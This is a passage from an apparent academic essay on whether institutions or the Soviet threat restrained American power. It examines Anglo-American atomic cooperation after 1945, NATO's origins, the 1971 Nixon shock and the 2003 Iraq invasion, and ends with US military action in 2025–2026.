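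*Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a later State Department memorandum by Arneson, describes how the talks to carry this out broke down. The Americans cited Article 102 of the UN Charter, which requires members to register their treaties, and worried that publicity would harm UN negotiations on international control. Then Britain announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium, and the Americans doubted whether they should help put them in a country so exposed to attack. Canada supported the Americans on Article 102. The United States was using its obligations under the UN Charter as a reason to refuse an ally what it had promised.

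By mid-April 1946 the talks were deadlocked, and Attlee appealed to Truman, who quotes his own answer in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs. Truman called the November wording "very general" and said he would not have signed if anyone had told him it covered help with building plants. Attlee replied on 7 June that Britain had concentrated on radar and jet propulsion during the war because it trusted the Americans to share what they learned. He added that Washington was still happy to cooperate over uranium, where it gained most.

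Truman sent no immediate answer. On 1 August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act, which in effect stopped American officials from giving Britain the information it wanted. Truman had a reasonable case about the Quebec Agreement, because it left plant designs to special arrangements. His refusal is much harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park promise, which does not appear in the passages he quotes.

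According to the International Churchill Society (2013), Congress learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, so it did not know that the bill broke a promise. It had tightened the bill's secrecy rules after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, whose sources included a British physicist. In this case, fear of the Soviet Union made the United States treat its closest ally worse, the opposite of what the threat explanation predicts.

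Once senators learned about the Quebec Agreement, they wanted further concessions from Britain. A U.S. Department of State record describes Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper as "very disturbed" that Washington needed British consent to use the bomb. A new arrangement in January 1948 removed that requirement and changed the division of uranium. The two countries had been splitting new ore equally, which left Britain with more than it could use while the American programme ran short. After the change, Arneson writes, the United States consistently received most of the supply. Britain got information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed.

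Ikenberry can fairly object that none of this tests a binding institution, since the promises were secret papers that Congress had never approved. But the episode weakens his argument that the openness of American democracy makes its promises credible. Britain could not appeal in public to secret agreements, and Congress was independent enough to override a president's word. When Bevin complained in June 1947, Douglas, the American ambassador in London, answered that the law bound his government. The Quebec Agreement had also created a standing body, the Combined Policy Committee, which survived the dispute and continued to allocate uranium but could not provide the information Britain wanted.

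Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952. It also kept asking the United States for a formal promise of consultation before using atomic weapons, but Washington was determined to decide alone, as Jones (2011) shows in *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation over Use of the Atomic Bomb*. Close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after the Soviet satellite Sputnik had alarmed Washington and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. With that bomb, Britain had more to offer, and the United States had less to hide from it.

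### How Washington used its atomic monopoly

The United States had the world's only atomic bombs until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. In September 1945 Acheson, then under secretary of state, told Truman that trying to keep the secret was futile and dangerous, and recommended international control. In June 1946 Washington proposed the Baruch Plan, under which a UN authority would run or inspect all dangerous atomic work. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was operating, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Moscow wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs first, and the talks failed. The offer was substantial, but the United States would have kept its nuclear lead until every other country had accepted inspection.

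The atomic monopoly did not give Washington much leverage over Moscow. In September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would make Soviet diplomats more accommodating, but it did not. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Truman sent about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the ones he sent could not carry atomic weapons, and he kept the bombs in civilian custody.

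No institution explains this caution. The United States had nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, too few to be sure of defeating a country whose army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Truman also saw the bomb as a weapon for killing civilians and was reluctant to use it again. The only formal agreement that gave another government a say in its use required British consent, and the United States had removed that requirement less than six months before the Berlin blockade began.

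The years before 1947 therefore partly support each side. The United States could design inclusive institutions without a Soviet enemy, but outside those institutions it freely used its advantage over Britain. The period was too short to show how it would have treated its allies over a longer peace.

### Marshall aid and an invited empire

American policy towards Western Europe became much more generous from 1947. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States provided about $13 billion over four years, mostly as grants, and in 1949 it joined NATO.

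The historian Melvyn Leffler gives the best account of the fears behind this change in *A Preponderance of Power* (1992). He argues that American officials, who did not expect a Soviet invasion, feared that hunger and political collapse would bring communists to power in France and Italy, and that Moscow might gain control of German industry without a war. The Second World War had convinced them that they could not let any rival dominate the resources of Europe and Asia. Helping the Western Europeans and giving them some say was a way to keep the United States far ahead.

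Leffler's evidence strongly supports the threat explanation, but it also complicates the timing test. If American officials already thought this way in 1945, they had strategic fears before containment began.

Geir Lundestad's *Empire by Invitation?* (1986) is about the Western European governments that asked for this help. Early in 1948 Bevin pressed Washington for an Atlantic pact while many American officials were still hesitant. Lundestad argued that the United States had its own reasons for expanding its influence, but that the Europeans' wishes helped determine how far and how fast it expanded, which was hardly true of the Soviet empire in the east.

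An invitation is good evidence that Western Europeans preferred American involvement to the alternatives, but weaker evidence that they thought institutions would restrain the United States. Britain asked for an Atlantic alliance less than two years after the McMahon Act and within months of the sterling crisis. It had recently experienced how Washington treated a dependent partner, but asked anyway because it needed help.

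Lascurettes's theory also fits this period, since NATO left out the Soviet Union and united other countries against it. Ikenberry replies that excluding communist states and binding democracies together were parts of the same policy. He may be right, but then the events of 1947 to 1950 cannot separate the two explanations, because the Soviet threat and the new institutions grew together. Only the form of the alliance helps distinguish them. Fear of Moscow explains why Washington wanted allies, but not why it gave them a joint council in Europe when it mostly signed separate treaties in Asia.

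### Germany as a second threat

NATO's founders were also worried about Germany. Britain and France signed the Treaty of Dunkirk, an alliance against renewed German aggression, on 4 March 1947, eight days before Truman announced his policy of containment to Congress. Deudney and Ikenberry write that NATO was as much a solution to the German problem as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. They quote Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary general, as saying that the alliance existed to keep the "Russians out, the Germans down, and the Americans in".

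They take this as evidence of what they call co-binding, in which countries tie one another into institutions that limit them all. Glaser draws the opposite conclusion from the British and French refusal to rely on a purely European institution.

Later events partly support both views. In 1950 France proposed a European army that would include German soldiers under common control. Britain stayed out, and in 1954 the French parliament rejected the treaty, partly because it feared that France would be left alone in the army with Germany. West Germany joined NATO instead. Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent, and the Germans accepted limits on their weapons. Yet France had agreed in 1951 to pool its coal and steel industries with Germany's. French governments seem to have trusted institutions to restrain Germany as long as American and British troops were there in case the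 institutions failed.

The German problem weakens the claim that the Soviet threat alone produced NATO. But it offers little support for the claim that NATO bound the United States, because Germany was the state that most needed binding.

### After the Soviet Union

The end of the Cold War should have shown whether the Soviet threat or institutional design had produced American restraint. Kenneth Waltz, the leading realist theorist of the time, wrote in 1993 that "NATO's days are not numbered, but its years are". Instead, the alliance fought its first wars, in the Balkans, and admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Ikenberry took this as confirmation that institutions and American restraint had been holding the alliance together all along.

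Realists have several other explanations. Wohlforth argues that balancing against so strong a state was hopeless, which explains why no hostile coalition formed, but not why the allies wanted to keep American troops on their soil. Schweller and Glaser emphasise benign American intentions, which explain that better. Inertia probably mattered too. In *‘Cold War’ Continuities*, Schwarz (1994) complained that American strategists kept promising bold new thinking and then recommending the status quo. Inertia can explain why NATO lasted, but not why it took on wars and new members. Poland and its neighbours wanted to join largely because they still feared Russia, so the threat had not disappeared for everyone.

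American records suggest another motive. In his review of Lascurettes, the historian Timothy Sayle reports that White House staff at the end of the Cold War wrote "paper after paper" on what had gone wrong in Europe when the United States was absent. They concluded that a united Germany had to stay in NATO, with American forces in Europe. Their concern was not mainly the Soviet Union, and it was not restraining Washington.

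Lascurettes treats 1989 as evidence for his theory, because American leaders saw no great new threat and, as he expects, did not rewrite the basic rules. Another reviewer, Seva Gunitsky, objected that this makes the theory hard to disprove, because one can infer whether a leading state felt threatened from whether it changed the rules.

NATO's survival after the Soviet collapse also gives Ikenberry's argument only limited support. It shows that the alliance could outlast its main enemy, which counts against the simplest version of the threat explanation. But an alliance can survive because its leader finds it useful, and the allies' decision to stay does not show whether NATO stopped Washington from doing anything. The harsher American conduct of 2025 and 2026 does not settle whether the threat or the institutions produced restraint, since it began more than thirty years after the threat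 had gone.

The WTO is a better test because it placed new limits on the United States. Congress approved it in December 1994, by 288 votes to 146 in the House and 76 to 24 in the Senate, when the Soviet Union no longer existed. The timing is imperfect, because the talks began in 1986 and negotiators had a draft of the dispute procedure by December 1991, the month the Soviet Union dissolved. The United States also got rules on patents and services that its companies badly wanted. It and the European Community then left the old GATT, so countries that rejected the new package would lose their guaranteed access to the two largest markets. This was the kind of go-it-alone power Gruber describes, but the United States had still accepted rulings it could no longer block.

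## The 1971 Nixon shock: a leading state breaks its own monetary rule

In August 1971, President Nixon broke the central monetary promise of the postwar order without consulting America's allies, and taxed their exports to make them change their exchange rates. The Soviet Union was still a dangerous rival, so if fear of Moscow explained American restraint, the allies should have been fairly safe from such rough treatment.

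### The gold-dollar promise

At Bretton Woods, governments agreed to fix the values of their currencies and to make large changes only with the IMF's approval. Most of them pegged to the dollar, and the United States sold gold to foreign governments and central banks at $35 an ounce. Monnet (2026), in *Persistence in a Changing World*, notes that no other country had to convert its currency into gold. Under the IMF treaty, a member could meet its duty either by keeping exchange rates in its own markets near their official values or by freely buying and selling gold, and only the United States chose gold.

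The promise to redeem dollars for gold gave other governments some leverage over Washington. A government that thought American policy too loose could exchange its dollars for gold, as France did in the 1960s. West Germany was less free to do so because it relied on American troops. In 1967, during a dispute over who should pay for those troops, the head of West Germany's central bank assured the Federal Reserve in writing that the bank would keep holding dollars without asking for gold.

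In 1960 the economist Robert Triffin described the weakness in this arrangement, now known as the Triffin dilemma. As trade grew, countries needed larger reserves, and most of the new reserves were dollars. They could get more dollars only if the United States paid out more abroad than it took in. But every year of such deficits left foreigners holding more claims on the same gold, which made the promise to exchange dollars for gold harder to believe. If Washington ended the deficits to protect its gold, the world would run short of reserves.

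At the end of 1950 the American gold stock was worth $22.8 billion, about two-thirds of official gold outside the Soviet Union, and foreign governments held only a few billion dollars. The State Department's *Table, February 4* puts American gold at $16.0 billion in September 1962, when seven Western European governments together held $5.3 billion in dollars. By 1966, according to the IMF's *Money Matters*, foreign official dollar holdings of over $14 billion had exceeded the American gold stock of $13.2 billion. The United States also needed about $10 billion of that gold to back its domestic currency, a requirement it dropped in 1968.

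An American statement in GATT's *Report of the Working Party on United States Temporary Import Surcharge* (1971) gives the position that August. Reserves of all kinds were $12.2 billion, and the United States owed foreign official holders more than $38 billion:

12.2 ÷ 38 ≈ 0.32

The United States had 32 cents in reserves for each dollar that a foreign government might present. Gold alone came to about $10 billion, or 26 cents per dollar. Washington would have had to raise the gold price from $35 an ounce to about $133 to cover every official claim with that gold. A bank also cannot pay all its depositors at once, but it survives as long as few of them ask for their money.

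### The weekend at Camp David

The Treasury had been preparing for some time. According to the State Department's *Volume Summary* of its records, a May 1971 Treasury paper called "Contingency" proposed using that spring's currency crisis to improve the American balance of payments and make other countries share more of the cost of world security. "Contingency" suggested suspending convertibility, restricting trade and reducing American forces in Europe and Japan. The Treasury was thus prepared to use the troops that had reassured Western Europe for twenty years as leverage in bargaining over exchange rates.

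In the second week of August, foreign central banks bought about $3.7 billion to stop their own currencies from rising. On Friday the 13th, officials heard that Britain wanted $3 billion in gold. Irwin (2012), in *The Nixon Shock after Forty Years*, explains that this was a garbled version of a British request for partial cover against a devaluation, and that Nixon had called his advisers together the day before.

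Nixon and his advisers met at Camp David, the presidential retreat in Maryland. The main figures were Treasury Secretary John Connally, his under secretary for monetary affairs Paul Volcker, Federal Reserve Chairman Arthur Burns, and budget director George Shultz. Nixon's other economic advisers and a speechwriter also attended. Nobody represented the State Department or the National Security Council, and Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, later complained that neither he nor the secretary of state had been given any say.

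Nixon's chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, recorded the argument in his diary (*H. R. Haldeman Diaries Collection*, 1971). Connally wanted to "close the gold window", meaning stop selling gold to foreign governments. Burns replied that a freeze on wages and prices, spending cuts and a temporary import tax would be enough to calm the markets, and that Volcker could then negotiate new exchange rates abroad while the United States went on selling gold. He warned that closing the window would be a unilateral act against other countries' interests and that they would retaliate.

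"Why keep worrying about other countries," Connally answered. He said that the United States could not cover its liabilities: "We're broke. Anyone can topple us." Volcker thought Burns exaggerated the danger, but agreed that everyone would dislike closing the window without promptly trying to negotiate. Volcker wanted to keep the import tax in reserve as a threat, while Connally wanted to impose it at once.

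On Friday night Nixon leaned towards Burns's view. At half past four the next morning he telephoned Haldeman, whose diary for that day is on the Nixon Library website, and said it might be good to close the gold window after all. By the afternoon he had decided to do it. He told Haldeman to describe the plan to the secretary of state as strong but "conciliatory" action towards a new monetary system.

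Haldeman's diary entries for the weekend do not mention the IMF. A Nixon Library (2020) log of a taped conversation earlier that week lists the IMF next to the possible closing of the gold window, but gives only the topics. GATT came up repeatedly at Camp David, mostly as legal cover for the import tax. Peter Peterson, an adviser on international economics, told Nixon that other members could not retaliate against a tax imposed to protect the balance of payments. Irwin thinks this seemed to settle the matter. The trade rules influenced how the administration justified the tax, and may have made Nixon more willing to impose it.

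Nixon announced the decisions on television on Sunday 15 August. The Richard Nixon Foundation's *The Challenge of Peace* quotes him as saying that he had told Connally to "suspend temporarily" the dollar's convertibility, but the United States never restored it.

### GATT's verdict on the surcharge

The import surcharge was a tax of up to 10 per cent on about half of American imports. It fell on 28 per cent of Japan's exports but only about 6 per cent of the European Community's. It also hurt Canada, although Canada had already let its currency rise. Developing countries protested that the United States sold more to them than it bought from them.

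GATT's working party of member governments reported in September. The United States argued that its trade surplus had disappeared and that it needed quick relief. GATT rules let a country in such difficulty impose import quotas, and the United States said its surcharge was milder. The IMF gave the United States some support, advising that the surcharge was within the bounds of what was necessary if nobody took other action, but that changing exchange rates would be better.

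The other governments replied that American inflation and outflows of capital mattered more than trade. All but one, which reserved its position, called the surcharge "inappropriate". They also found it incompatible with GATT wherever it raised a duty above the maximum the United States had promised. They urged Washington to remove it soon but set no deadline, and said they were reluctant to retaliate.

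GATT members had shown less powerful countries the same leniency. A Senate Finance Committee document notes that they had tolerated other countries' surcharges, even when a working party thought the surcharges broke the rules. The ruling had little visible effect on Washington. In November, according to Hansard, a British minister told Parliament he understood that the United States would lift the surcharge only as part of a general monetary settlement.

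### From the Smithsonian Agreement to floating rates

Connally opened by asking Japan to raise the yen by 24 per cent and West Germany to raise the mark by 18 per cent. He also wanted freer access to foreign markets and more allied spending on defence. France refused to raise the franc against gold and insisted that Washington devalue the dollar instead. The surcharge was little use against France, because it covered only about 4 per cent of French exports. West Germany would not formally raise the mark unless the franc rose too.

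"I'll be damned if we raise the price of gold," Nixon said that autumn. But Kissinger feared lasting damage to the alliances, and Burns showed him a list of the retaliatory measures the main trading partners were planning. In December Nixon met the French president, Georges Pompidou, in the Azores and agreed to raise the price and drop the surcharge.

Ten governments completed the bargain at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 17 and 18 December. The United States raised the official price of gold from $35 to $38 an ounce but still refused to sell it. The yen rose by 16.9 per cent against the dollar, the mark by 13.6, and the pound and franc by 8.6. Two days later Nixon lifted the surcharge, which had been in force for four months.

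The new rates did not last. Britain let the pound float in June 1972. That summer, according to the State Department's *International Monetary Policy, 1969–1972*, Kissinger's staff worried that Europeans would think Washington was leaving them to defend the Smithsonian rates alone. The United States devalued again in February 1973, and in March the other main currencies began to float against the dollar.

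Changing the law to match took five more years. France wanted an eventual return to fixed rates, the United States wanted freedom to float, and they compromised in November 1975. IMF members agreed the terms in Jamaica the following January, and the amendment to the IMF treaty took effect in April 1978. It abolished the official price of gold and let each member choose almost any exchange-rate arrangement except a link to gold. Members promised not to manipulate their rates for unfair advantage, and the IMF became responsible for monitoring their policies. A return to a general system of fixed rates would need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States could block any attempt to bind it to such a system again.

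### Was the promise impossible to keep?

Realists see 1971 as the clearest case of a hegemon discarding a rule once it began to hurt. Institutionalists reply that the surcharge lasted only four months, that the IMF survived, and that governments negotiated the rules that followed. Others think the promise was bound to fail, so breaking it is little evidence about American good faith. *The Collapse of the Bretton Woods Fixed Exchange Rate System* (Garber 1993) calls the collapse one of the most accurately predicted major economic events. Jeffrey Garten's history *Three Days at Camp David*, quoted in The Foreign Service Journal (2022), describes the decisions as part of a "fundamental transition" away from American dominance.

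The arithmetic supports this last reading for August 1971. Burns might have gained some weeks or months, but no policy could have made 26 cents of gold cover a dollar. American conduct in the preceding years casts more doubt on the country's good faith. Bordo (2018), in *The Imbalances of the Bretton Woods System 1965 to 1973*, argues that the underlying cause of the collapse was rising American inflation after 1965, which expansionary spending and monetary policy produced. If so, the United States could have kept the promise longer by accepting higher interest rates and slower growth. Nixon instead pressed Burns for easier money before the 1972 election.

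Bordo and Humpage (2014), in *Federal Reserve Policy and Bretton Woods*, found that gold losses had little influence on the Federal Reserve, even after they became serious in 1958, because the Treasury kept finding temporary ways to protect the dollar. Some of these were real sacrifices, such as a tax on Americans who bought foreign bonds. But even while Washington kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold, that promise scarcely restrained monetary policy, which mattered most.

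The United States also had a lawful alternative, because the IMF treaty allowed a country to change its currency's value with the Fund's approval. Several economists had proposed doubling the price of gold. American officials disliked the loss of prestige and did not want to enrich South Africa and the Soviet Union, the main gold producers. They also expected other countries to devalue by the same amount, which would have left exchange rates unchanged. That objection was fair, but it does not explain why they acted in secret in August 1971.

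The import surcharge is much better evidence for the realists than the closing of the gold window. The shortage of gold did not require it, the economists at Camp David mostly opposed it, and its purpose was to make other governments offer concessions. Those governments had also lost by trusting the United States. Before August, a central bank with $1 billion could have claimed 28.6 million ounces of gold. At the Smithsonian price its dollars were worth only 26.3 million ounces, and it could no longer exchange them for gold. West Germany, which had promised not to ask for gold, lost more than France, which had taken it.

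The institutionalists are right that Washington settled for much less than it had demanded. Volcker thought the devaluation fell well short of what the country needed, and the request for more defence spending disappeared from the talks. Kissinger's concern for the alliances is the kind of restraint Ikenberry's theory predicts. But it reflected the general value of the allies' cooperation, and neither the IMF's rules nor GATT's ruling forced the retreat. The IMF's managing director, Pierre-Paul Schweitzer, angered the administration by publicly urging the United States to devalue, and it later refused to support him for another term.

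Congress limited future surcharges more firmly than GATT had. The Trade Act of 1974 gave presidents explicit power to impose a surcharge for balance-of-payments reasons, but capped the rate at 15 per cent and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extended it.

### What the United States lost

If the promise had bound the United States as tightly as the self-binding account implies, breaking it should have done the country serious harm. Some harmful effects came quickly. In January 1972 oil companies agreed to pay exporting countries about 8.5 per cent more to make up for the dollar's fall. By the end of the decade the dollar had lost about half its value against the mark, and American inflation had passed 13 per cent. In 1979 members of the European Community set up their own system of linked exchange rates, partly to protect themselves from the dollar's swings.

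In November 1978, a run on the dollar forced President Carter to draw $3 billion from the IMF and announce plans to borrow in marks and Swiss francs. Foreign investors wanted protection against a further fall in the dollar, as central banks had once had through the American promise to exchange dollars for gold. It is hard to say how much of this pressure came from breaking that promise, because inflation and the oil crises would have weakened the dollar anyway.

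The larger loss never came. At Camp David, one adviser worried that the dollar would stop being the measure of the world's currencies, and Nixon replied, correctly, that this wasn't necessarily so. Japan added $2.7 billion to its reserves in the week after his speech because it cared more about holding down the yen than punishing Washington. In 1980, the dollar still made up roughly two-thirds of the world's foreign exchange reserves. Hegemonic stability theory can explain this, since the United States still supplied the largest financial market and the most useful currency. In the promise-keeping condition, the yearly loss of cooperation was small because other governments had nowhere better to put their money.

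## The 2003 invasion of Iraq without Security Council authorisation

When the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, it broke a more serious rule than its promise to exchange dollars for gold. This time it wanted things its allies could easily refuse, such as troops and the use of their territory.

The UN Charter allows self-defence only "if an armed attack occurs", and any other use of force needs the Security Council's authorisation. Iraq had not attacked the United States, so the legal case for the invasion depended mainly on whether the Council had authorised it.

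### From Resolution 1441 to the invasion

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its nuclear programme. On 8 November 2002 it voted 15 to 0 for Resolution 1441, which found Iraq in breach of that order, gave it a final opportunity to comply, and warned of "serious consequences" if it did not. The United States and Britain had proposed the text, and several other members feared that it would let the two countries go to war without a further vote.

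When the UN Security Council voted on the resolution at its *4644th meeting* (2002), the American ambassador, John Negroponte, told members that it contained no "hidden triggers" and no "automaticity". He said that if Iraq committed another breach, the matter would return to the Council for discussion, but that if the Council then failed to act decisively, the resolution would not stop any member from enforcing the earlier ones. Mexico's ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, understood the text to rule out automatic force without the Council's explicit agreement. Both could vote for it because it required the Council to meet but left open whether the Council had to approve a war.

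Inspectors returned to Iraq that month. According to *Statement by Sir John Chilcot* (2016), which summarised the findings of the British inquiry he had led, President Bush decided in December that inspections would not work and that the United States would attack early in 2003. At the end of January the British prime minister, Tony Blair, accepted this timetable, and Bush agreed to seek a further resolution to help Blair. The inspectors meanwhile reported that Iraqi cooperation was far from perfect but improving, according to the Iraq Inquiry (2016), and France, Germany and Russia wanted them to continue.

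The sponsors of the further resolution needed nine votes and could count on only four, from the United States, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria, but Blair blamed its failure on France, which had threatened a veto. The sponsors gave up on 17 March, and the invasion began three days later. Blair's government claimed to be upholding the Council's authority, but Chilcot concluded that Britain was undermining it by acting without the support of a majority of the Council.

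### The argument from earlier resolutions

American and British lawyers based their case on Resolution 678 of November 1990, which had authorised force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait and restore peace in the region. Resolution 687 had set the terms of the ceasefire in 1991, including disarmament. The lawyers argued that the ceasefire had only suspended the authority to use force, and that Iraq's failure to disarm revived it. Resolution 1441 had confirmed the breach, so in their view no further vote was necessary.

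The American and British governments disagreed about who could decide that Iraq had broken the ceasefire terms again. The American government thought any UN member state could judge this for itself. Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, wrote on 7 March 2003 that he knew of no other government that held this view.

Most international lawyers rejected the argument. The Council had authorised force in 1990 to free Kuwait, which by 2003 had been free for twelve years. Resolution 687 also left any further steps to the Council, not to individual members. If one state could revive an old authorisation on its own judgement, the governments that had insisted on removing automaticity from Resolution 1441 would have gained nothing.

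Goldsmith had told Blair in mid-January that a further resolution would be necessary. By the end of February he thought there was a "reasonable case" without one. He said he had been influenced by the negotiating history of Resolution 1441, the unanimous opinion of American legal advisers, and the views of the British foreign secretary (UK Human Rights Blog, 2016). He still warned that a court might well disagree. After the armed forces and civil service asked for a clearer answer, he advised that the "better view" was that the war would be lawful.

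The *Report of the Dutch Committee of Inquiry on the War in Iraq* (2010) is more damaging to the legal case for the invasion, because the Netherlands had supported the war politically, though it sent no troops to the invasion. Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch Supreme Court, led the committee, which the Dutch cabinet had appointed. *Forging International Order*, a study of the inquiry, explains that the Dutch government had relied on a "corpus theory", which treated the Security Council's resolutions on Iraq as a single body of authority. The committee found that the resolutions of the 1990s gave no mandate for the invasion and that nobody could reasonably read one into Resolution 1441. The British inquiry expressed no view on legality because it said only a properly constituted court could decide the question.

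The Charter clearly mattered to the British government, which needed a legal opinion before its forces would fight. It had less visible effect on the American decision. Bush had chosen war before he sought a further Security Council resolution, and when that effort failed he kept to his timetable.

### Money, troops and Turkey's refusal

In 1990 the United States obtained Council authorisation before attacking Iraq. *Coercion Through IOs* (Thompson 2006) reports that almost forty countries then contributed personnel and that allies paid the United States $54 billion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait gave over $16 billion each, Japan $10 billion and Germany more than $6 billion. The war cost the United States about $61 billion, so its allies covered almost nine-tenths of the cost.

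In 2003, Britain sent about 45,000 troops, Australia about 2,000 and Poland around 200. No group of allies offered to pay for the war, on which the United States had spent roughly $800 billion by the end of 2011. The missing resolution explains only part of the difference from the Gulf War of 1990–91. In 1990 Iraq had just seized Kuwait and seemed to threaten Saudi Arabia, so those two countries, the largest financial contributors, were paying for their own defence. In 2003 many governments thought the war was unnecessary.

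Turkey provides a clearer comparison. Washington wanted to send about 62,000 troops through Turkey to open a northern front, and offered billions of dollars in aid. On 1 March 2003 the Turkish parliament voted 264 to 250 in favour, with 19 abstentions, but the motion needed a majority of those present and fell three votes short. A Turkish diplomat told Thompson that a UN resolution would have changed public opinion enough to allow more active help. The diplomat had an obvious reason to blame the embarrassing vote on the lack of a resolution, but a resolution would have had to sway only a few legislators to change the result.

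The refusal forced the American army to change its invasion plan, but Baghdad still fell within three weeks. The United States needed more help to hold Iraq than it had needed to capture Baghdad.

On 22 May 2003 the Council adopted Resolution 1483 by 14 votes to none. The resolution recognised the United States and Britain as occupying powers, lifted most sanctions on Iraq and let the occupiers spend Iraq's oil revenue. France, Germany and Russia had opposed the war but voted for the resolution, so within nine weeks of the invasion the governments that had refused to authorise it were helping the United States to manage the aftermath. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1511 in October, authorising a multinational force under American command, and endorsed an interim Iraqi government in Resolution 1546 in June 2004, but none of the three resolutions declared the invasion lawful.

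Other governments were much more reluctant to send soldiers. In July 2003 India turned down an American request for a division of about 17,000 troops, saying it could consider sending them under an explicit UN mandate. The Security Council provided one in October, but India still sent no troops. The missing mandate may therefore have been partly a polite excuse, or India may have lost interest as the violence grew.

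### Was the price small?

Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) argue in *International Relations Theory and the Case against Unilateralism* that scholars confused opposition to the war with opposition to how Bush started it. Germany's chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said he would oppose an invasion even if the Council approved it. He was facing defeat in an election and needed antiwar voters. President Jacques Chirac of France appealed to the Council's authority, but he also expected a long and bloody occupation that would increase terrorism. Council approval would not have removed either man's main reason for opposing the war.

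They make a similar point about Afghanistan. The United States did not ask the Council to authorise the 2001 invasion specifically, yet it met far less hostility because most governments thought the war had a good purpose.

Ikenberry had warned that when the United States violates core rules, its commitment to other agreements becomes suspect "and the entire multilateral edifice crumbles". Lisa Martin, Keohane's co-author, thought the American reputation for self-binding had been "largely destroyed". Brooks and Wohlforth reply by citing George Downs and Michael Jones, who argue that a state has several reputations rather than one. A government that breaks a promise about war may still be a reliable partner in trade, so other governments have little reason to punish it there. Brooks and Wohlforth extended the argument in *World Out of Balance*, claiming that the need for a good general reputation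 hardly constrains the security policy of a sufficiently powerful state.

Events after 2003 support the critics against Ikenberry's stronger prediction. NATO took command of the international force in Afghanistan in August 2003 and admitted seven new members the next year. The IMF and WTO operated much as before. If allies were punishing the United States for the invasion, they mostly limited this to cooperation over Iraq.

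The opinion data are more favourable to Ikenberry. Thompson compares polls showing that about 70 per cent of Western Europeans supported intervention in 1990, while only 19 per cent of Europeans did in January 2003. Slovakia was the only one of thirty European countries where more people agreed than disagreed that the United States should intervene without UN approval. The prospect of approval raised support for the war by 30 to 50 per cent in most European Union countries and by 56 per cent in Australia.

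These poll answers are hypothetical, and respondents may have assumed that the Council would approve the war only if inspectors found dangerous weapons. Their answers would then reflect stronger evidence as well as Council approval. But Brooks and Wohlforth want to separate procedure from policy, which is hard to do if voters judge a war partly by whether the Council has approved it.

Surveys by the Pew Research Center recorded a wider loss of goodwill. Between 2002 and March 2003, the share of people with a favourable view of the United States fell from 61 to 25 per cent in Germany and from 63 to 31 per cent in France. Both figures had recovered to the mid-40s by about May, but in 2008 only 31 per cent of Germans and 42 per cent of French people viewed the country favourably. A year later, under Barack Obama, the figures were 64 and 75 per cent. Europeans seem to have blamed Bush more than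 the United States, and they forgave the country once he left office. This makes the promise-keeping condition harder to meet, especially for a president who will have left office before relations improve.

Brooks and Wohlforth accept that the Bush administration damaged American legitimacy, but they think much of the damage was avoidable. One French diplomat told them that American officials used to visit Paris to explain any new NATO doctrine, even when Washington had already settled the wording. But his government learned of Bush's doctrine of preventive war from the White House website.

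### Why Washington asked

The United States was able to invade Iraq without the Security Council's help, but it still spent six months seeking the Council's support. Thompson attributes this effort to what other governments and their voters learn from the Council about a proposed war.

Foreign leaders know a good deal about military affairs but cannot be sure what a powerful state intends. Going to the Security Council takes time, limits that state's freedom of action, and exposes its conduct to scrutiny by governments with different interests. A state planning to dominate a whole region would be less willing to accept these constraints, so accepting them suggests limited aims. Voters know much less and look for a simple way to judge a war. They learn little from the approval of like-minded allies, who would probably have agreed anyway. A Council that includes Russia, China and several developing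 countries is harder to persuade, so its approval is better evidence that a war serves more than one country's interests.

The 1990 crisis fits this account well. In August the United States waited for a resolution before using force against ships that broke the embargo on Iraq, although Britain's prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, wanted to stop them at once. By November every European and Arab member of the emerging coalition except Britain had made Council approval a condition for supporting an attack. The Soviet Union wanted to give Iraq until 31 January to leave Kuwait, the United States wanted an earlier date, and they settled on 15 January. President George H. W. Bush later wrote that marching on Baghdad would have gone far beyond what the resolutions allowed, though the likely burden of an occupation also discouraged him.

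Thompson's book *Channels of Power* (2009) applies the argument to American policy on Iraq up to the 2003 invasion. By going to war after failing to win a majority in the Security Council, George W. Bush gave other governments information about his intentions, and several in the Middle East feared that Iraq was only the first target.

The theory only partly supports the self-binding account. It explains why a powerful state may accept limits, but Thompson doubts that international organisations can usually hold such a state to a course it wants to abandon, and he gives 2003 as his example. In 1990 the Council could make American restraint believable because Washington wanted the support that came with it. In 2003 the Council could withhold its approval but had no other means of stopping the invasion.

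### Force in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has again made it common to intervene without seeking approval, a practice that Thompson described in 2006 as "now virtually obsolete". The United States bombed the Houthi movement in Yemen from March to May 2025 and three Iranian nuclear sites that June. In September it began destroying boats in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York for trial. On 28 February the United States and Israel began a much larger bombing campaign against Iran, which killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

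The United States did not ask the Council to authorise any of these attacks. It justified the strikes on Iran as self-defence, including the defence of Israel, and described the capture of Maduro as law enforcement. It did not claim, as government lawyers had in 2003, that the Council had already given permission.

Yet the same administration went to the Council when it wanted other countries to provide soldiers, which it had not needed for bombing Iran. In September 2025 it won authorisation for a larger international force to fight gangs in Haiti, and in November for an international force in Gaza. Thompson's argument fits these cases, since governments find it easier to send troops under a UN mandate.

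In 2026, the United States still wanted to use its allies' bases for its campaign against Iran. Spain refused. Britain also refused at first, then allowed American forces to use them for limited strikes on Iranian missile sites. Like Turkey's vote in 2003, these refusals made the war more awkward to fight but did not prevent it.

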